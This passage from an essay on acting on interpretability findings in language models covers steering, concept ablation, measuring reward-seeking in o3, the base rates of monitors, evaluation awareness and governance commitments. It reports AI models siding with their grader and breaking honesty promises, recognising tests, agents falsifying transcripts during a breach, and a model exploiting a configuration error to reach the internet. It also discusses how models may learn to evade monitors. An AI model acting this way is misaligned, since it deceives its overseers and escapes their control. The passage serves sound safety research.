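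The researchers tested preventative steering on two small open models, with training data that encouraged malice, sycophancy or made-up facts. It limited the traits and did less damage to general knowledge than subtracting the vector after training. Steering only one layer didn't always prevent the trait completely. Developers also need to know which trait to expect, and adding the wrong vector could leave the real problem unsolved.

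**Persona features and corrective fine-tuning.** OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates how fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after such training. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became much more active. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them, so the feature was contributing to the behavior.

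The developers repaired the fault with ordinary further training on good answers. A few hundred examples restored good behaviour, and in one case about 120 examples of secure code were enough. The internal feature helped explain the fault, but a developer who noticed the bad answers could repair the model without it. The feature may be more useful as an early warning, because it could become more active before the standard test found any malicious answers.

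Corrective training takes few resources, but it needs the same checks as any other repair. The experiment looked at damage from a short round of fine-tuning. A trait learned over a long reinforcement-learning run may be much harder to remove.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that removes unwanted directions from a model's activations during training. Researchers first look for directions that become important when a model trains on the data, and a person or another model judges which ones represent unwanted concepts. The developer then trains the model with those directions projected out. Relying on them can't improve the model's score on the training examples, so the model has to learn the task another way. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

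Concept ablation cut malicious answers about tenfold on the insecure-code problem, and the model still learned the coding task about as well. The researchers also tested the method on questions where a spurious cue matched the right answer in every training example. Group DRO and rebalancing can't help with these questions because the training data contains no counterexamples. Concept ablation improved results on several of these tasks but not all. It depends on finding a direction that represents the unwanted concept and little else, and someone has to recognise that concept.

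The last two methods would be worth trying on medical models too, particularly when counterexamples are hard to collect. For language models, all three methods need access to the weights, so a company that only accesses a model through its developer's servers would have to ask the developer.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured what they call reward-seeking, a trait that is harder to repair because it concerns the grader itself. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers have to create situations where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

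They could write in the prompt that the grader likes one thing and the user another, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. So they changed what the model had learned instead:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
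3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If R is the share of answers with the feature, the difference between the copies is

**gap = logit R(grader prefers the feature) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)**

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), which makes changes comparable for common and rare features. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The swap matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right one each time.

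They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against the leadership. They also tried a task that the model can finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

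| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it when documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The log-odds figures follow from the percentages.)

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents. So the documents about finishing the task barely changed its behaviour, while those about honesty made it far more honest. The model could clearly keep its promise, which is encouraging, but its honesty seems to have depended on what it had learned about the grader, and a test of honesty alone wouldn't reveal that.

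These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The measurements also cover only coding and similar tasks. Still, the increase over one training run is worrying because developers keep using more reinforcement learning. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack also raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

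Counterexamples can stop a model from relying on a chest drain because the label comes from a source other than the drain. Here the grader supplies the label, so a model that correctly predicts which answers the grader will favour will score highly on every new example. Training therefore can't penalise the model for following the grader, and it rewards the model for following the grader's mistakes.

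Developers can partly address the problem by correcting faulty graders and removing exercises that reward cheating, so that a model gains less from studying the grader. They can also use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to associate it with disobeying instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly. Steering Fable 5 away from its grader representation changed its behaviour, but it is unclear whether a model trained that way would stop tracking the grader or represent it differently. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking throughout training and looking for ways to reduce it, but developers have not agreed on what to do if reward-seeking increases.

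## Setting rules in advance for findings inside language models

Developers often learn of an unwanted trait shortly before a release, when the model looks good in other ways. That is a bad time to decide how much evidence is enough, as OpenAI found when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

A developer can instead decide in advance what it must do after a finding. The steps for a medical model are a reasonable starting point, but they need changes, mainly because there are no verified labels for a trait such as deceptiveness.

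### Confirming that a feature matters

Confirming a finding by intervention also works well in language models. An investigator with access to the weights can strengthen or weaken an internal pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as OpenAI did with its "toxic persona" feature. Like an insertion test on an image, this needs a control, such as intervening along random directions with the same strength.

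A doctor could go through all 46 inputs of the readable pneumonia model, but a language model accepts any text, so there is no fixed list of inputs to check. A feature that has no effect on 1,000 short prompts may still affect behaviour in a long task with internet access. Tests can therefore show that a feature affects behaviour somewhere, but they can't rule out effects in situations the investigator didn't try.

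An intervention also doesn't establish what the feature represents. Tools that translate activations into sentences can suggest an answer, though some of the details are fabricated. The May and June issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, recommends trusting recurring themes over specific details and using the tools to generate hypotheses for other methods to check. Under a sensible rule, such a translation would be enough to start an investigation but not to settle it.

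### Estimating harm without an answer key

A laboratory test can usually determine whether a mole was a melanoma, but no such test can determine whether a model was being deceptive. The lack of a test affects the detectors as well as the harm estimate. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to build a detector. The developer collects labelled examples and trains a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, so the accuracy of the labels limits the accuracy of the detector.

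Labels can contain both false negatives and false positives. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test that looked for covert actions in response to a harmful plan. Claude Opus responded every time by openly flagging the plan in its report, but the test counted only covert actions and so recorded a response rate of 12%. The same kind of test made OpenAI's o1 appear to scheme because it scored an empty file as a covert violation. These tests measured behaviour, but an internal detector trained on their labels would probably have learned the same mistakes.

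Researchers can get more certain labels by deliberately training a model to misbehave, but such models may be too artificial. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, written by the organiser of one such project, reports that the project's deceptive models were too simple for the results to carry over even to current leading models.

Haralambiev (2026) points out that deception detectors assume a conflict between a model's true goals and its stated behaviour, which leaves a trace in the activations. A model that does harm without this conflict may leave no trace for the detectors to find.

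A developer can avoid some of these problems by defining the trait narrowly. "The model said it had run the tests, but the log shows it hadn't" is much easier to label than "the model was deceptive". The narrow definition misses other kinds of deception, but reviewers will usually agree on which cases fit it.

Test results can also understate the harm if the model recognises the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to detect this recognition. The researchers took a model's average activations on test prompts and subtracted its average on prompts from real use, which gave a direction for "this is a test". A developer could score its own test prompts along that direction and check whether the model misbehaves less often on those with high scores. The direction might partly reflect formatting, though, so evidence from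 real use is better when available. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing.

### When one episode in a thousand is bad

Suppose an internal detector catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and 1 episode in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good episodes, or 999. The share of flags that are right is

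**90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%**

This is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common bad episodes are. The table gives the numbers for 100,000 episodes.

| Frequency of bad episodes | Bad episodes flagged | Good episodes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 of 1,000 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

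The lower rows are realistic. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, OpenAI's monitor found each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour in less than 1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. At that time it had found no sabotage or scheming in real use.

Even if only 8.3% of flagged episodes are bad, a flag is still informative, because a flagged episode is about 83 times as likely to be bad as one chosen at random. Whether that justifies automatic action depends on how disruptive the action is. Stopping every flagged episode would interrupt about 11 good ones for each bad one. That is acceptable if the interruption is a short pause that a second check can end, but not if it destroys a day's work or closes a customer's account.

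Automatic action is easier to justify when it is triggered by an event rather than a suspected trait, because people can tell that something has gone wrong without judging the model's motives. For example, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if a model reaches the internet.

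Reviewing every flag by hand quickly becomes impractical. At ten minutes each, the 1,089 flags would take about 180 hours. OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of episodes. At the same rates, the flags from 10 million episodes would take one person roughly ten years to review.

Developers therefore put cheaper automated checks before the human reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of layers that starts with activation probes, simple detectors like the one in the example. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built systems in which a probe passes suspicious cases to a language model, according to the January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*. But those two systems look for misuse by people, so their results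 don't show how well probes detect a misaligned model.

Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. About 81 bad episodes and 50 good ones then reach a person, so 62% of the remaining flags are right. But the system now catches 81% of bad episodes instead of 90%. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same episodes, such as a short story about a liar, the second check removes far fewer false flags.

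A release decision depends on how often the model misbehaves, which developers can't reliably infer from the number of flags. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless episodes and 90% of bad ones. Over 100,000 episodes, a model with no bad episodes would produce 1,000 flags, and a model with 100 bad episodes would produce 1,089. If the false-alarm rate on the harmless model were 1.1% instead, that model would produce 1,100 flags and look worse than the other one. Few developers could measure the rate that precisely, particularly as it may change with each new model.

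Reviewers therefore need to judge a random sample of episodes, including unflagged ones. If they find no bad episode among about 3,000, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. This works only if they can recognise a bad episode, which is another reason to define the trait narrowly. For the most severe behaviour, a developer shouldn't wait to estimate a rate. One confirmed case of a model disabling its own monitoring is enough to stop a release until somebody understands why.

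### Choosing a response

A developer can restrict a language model much as a hospital can limit a detector to patients for whom it works. For example, the developer can remove the model's internet access or keep it away from certain tasks. A company can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because other people have copies.

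Warnings are less useful for language models than for medical image classifiers. A doctor who is warned about surgical ink can see it and keep it out of the photograph, but a user who is warned that a model is sometimes deceptive can't tell which answers to distrust. A warning may work for a narrow fault, such as a tendency to claim falsely that tests have passed, because a programmer can rerun the tests.

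### Repairing the model and keeping some checks out of training

Developers can use counterexamples to repair a language model when a person or a record can reliably supply the right answer. It is harder to decide whether they should also train the model against its internal detectors, because the model may learn to evade a detector instead of giving up the bad behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* raises this concern about probes and reinforcement learning.

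There is still a good case for using internal signals, because a grader that sees only finished answers will reward a convincing lie. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the danger that a model becomes deceptive, passes its evaluations by deceiving the evaluators, and does harm after release. With reliable lie detection, developers could catch the deception during evaluation, change the training and try again. Using detectors to guide changes to training in this way is less direct than making them part of the reward, but it has the same appeal of giving developers information about faults they can't see in the output.

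Information from inside models may become more valuable. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than before. It says that further declines in monitorability would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour, and that it is investigating alternatives such as activation monitoring. Concept ablation and preventative steering also use internal directions during training, and both reduced unwanted traits in experiments.

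The two positions are compatible if developers have more than one check. They could use some internal signals in training and hold others back to test the result. The held-back checks should use different data and, if possible, a different method, because two probes trained on the same labels are likely to miss the same things. Developers with only one good detector for a dangerous trait should save it for testing.

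Even a check kept out of the reward can become less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing a check by luck. If a developer produces ten faulty versions and releases the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming independent results. A separate team should therefore run the held-back checks, record every use and replace a check after a few attempts. FAR.AI's cycle of finding and correcting failures needs this protection too.

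Repairs are also harder to recheck in a language model than in a medical model, because a language model may recognise the test and behave better on it, which a mole classifier can't do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tried training methods to reduce scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden goals), but found signs that the models recognised the tests. The improvement may have been partly real, but a test the model recognises can't show how much. Before counting a trait as repaired, the developer should therefore also check the model in ordinary use, or at least in a realistic simulation of it.

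### Replacing the model but keeping a copy

Internal checks built for one model may not work on its replacement. A direction that represents deception in the first model may represent nothing useful in the next, so the developer has to refit the detector and remeasure its error rates.

Developers should also keep the old model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Evidence from inside the model would have been a useful check on what the agents had written, but METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

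Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. This doesn't mean interpretability would have prevented the breach. OpenAI wrote that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. But investigators can't look inside a model they can't run, so a developer should preserve the weights and transcripts as soon as an incident comes to light.

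### What current commitments require

A US medical-device manufacturer's duty to report a correction begins when it starts correcting a fault. Some of OpenAI's commitments can take effect earlier, when a finding weakens the company's reasons for thinking a model is safe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will reassess the risks and update its Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier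 uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

An interpretability finding could meet that standard, but OpenAI doesn't list such findings as a trigger. The framework also covers only severe risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It probably wouldn't cover a finding that a model flatters its users.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on capability thresholds. The company won't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development too. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning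 run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, neither of which was a discovery about the model's internals.

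OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the stages from research to public release. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model and again before the public can. OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. Employees can flag incidents for possible disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group.

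The activation probe in OpenAI's monitoring system is the closest thing in these documents to an interpretability trigger. A signal from inside the model can start a review of one episode, but it doesn't by itself oblige the company to reconsider the release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI has also called for shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards work. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left the exact threshold open.

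The European Commission can act even if a developer doesn't. Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act allow it to evaluate a general-purpose model and, if it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, to require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Neither article mentions interpretability, but a finding from inside a model could be part of the evidence.

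In the United States, six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates that the companies later agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
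- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments mentions interpretability evidence, and the auditors have no deadline. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a large loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the usefulness of an audit is limited by the evidence the auditor can see.

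OpenAI has separately invited four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. One is the interpretability company Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Another, the research group Transluce, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Outsiders with this much access could make the kind of finding that the commitments don't yet mention.

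### Rules a developer could write now

OpenAI's framework already lists conditions under which its safety reasoning may fail, and such rules would fit well there. A developer could add, for example, that the reasoning no longer holds if a model misbehaves much more often when researchers suppress its recognition that it is being tested. The table suggests what different findings should require.

| Finding | What the developer should have to do |
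|---|---|
| A feature or probe suggests a dangerous trait | Preserve the model and test the feature by intervention before a fixed deadline |
| A detector flags one episode | Pause it if a pause does little harm, then send it to a second check |
| An intervention changes dangerous behaviour, and reviewers confirm real cases | Reopen the safety judgement and halt wider release until they have estimated the rate |
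| Reviewers confirm one case of the most severe behaviour | Stop the release and restrict internal use at once |
| A held-back check fails after a repair | Treat the repair as failed, and don't train against that check |
| A finding meets a listed condition for failure | Update the safety report and tell the auditor, and the regulator where the law requires it |

The first row should require little evidence, because an intervention test costs a developer far less than a cancelled release. The deadline matters more, because without one a busy team can leave a suspicious feature unexamined until after launch. If the developer wants to release the model despite a confirmed finding, someone outside the product team should have to approve the exception in writing, and the auditor should receive a copy.
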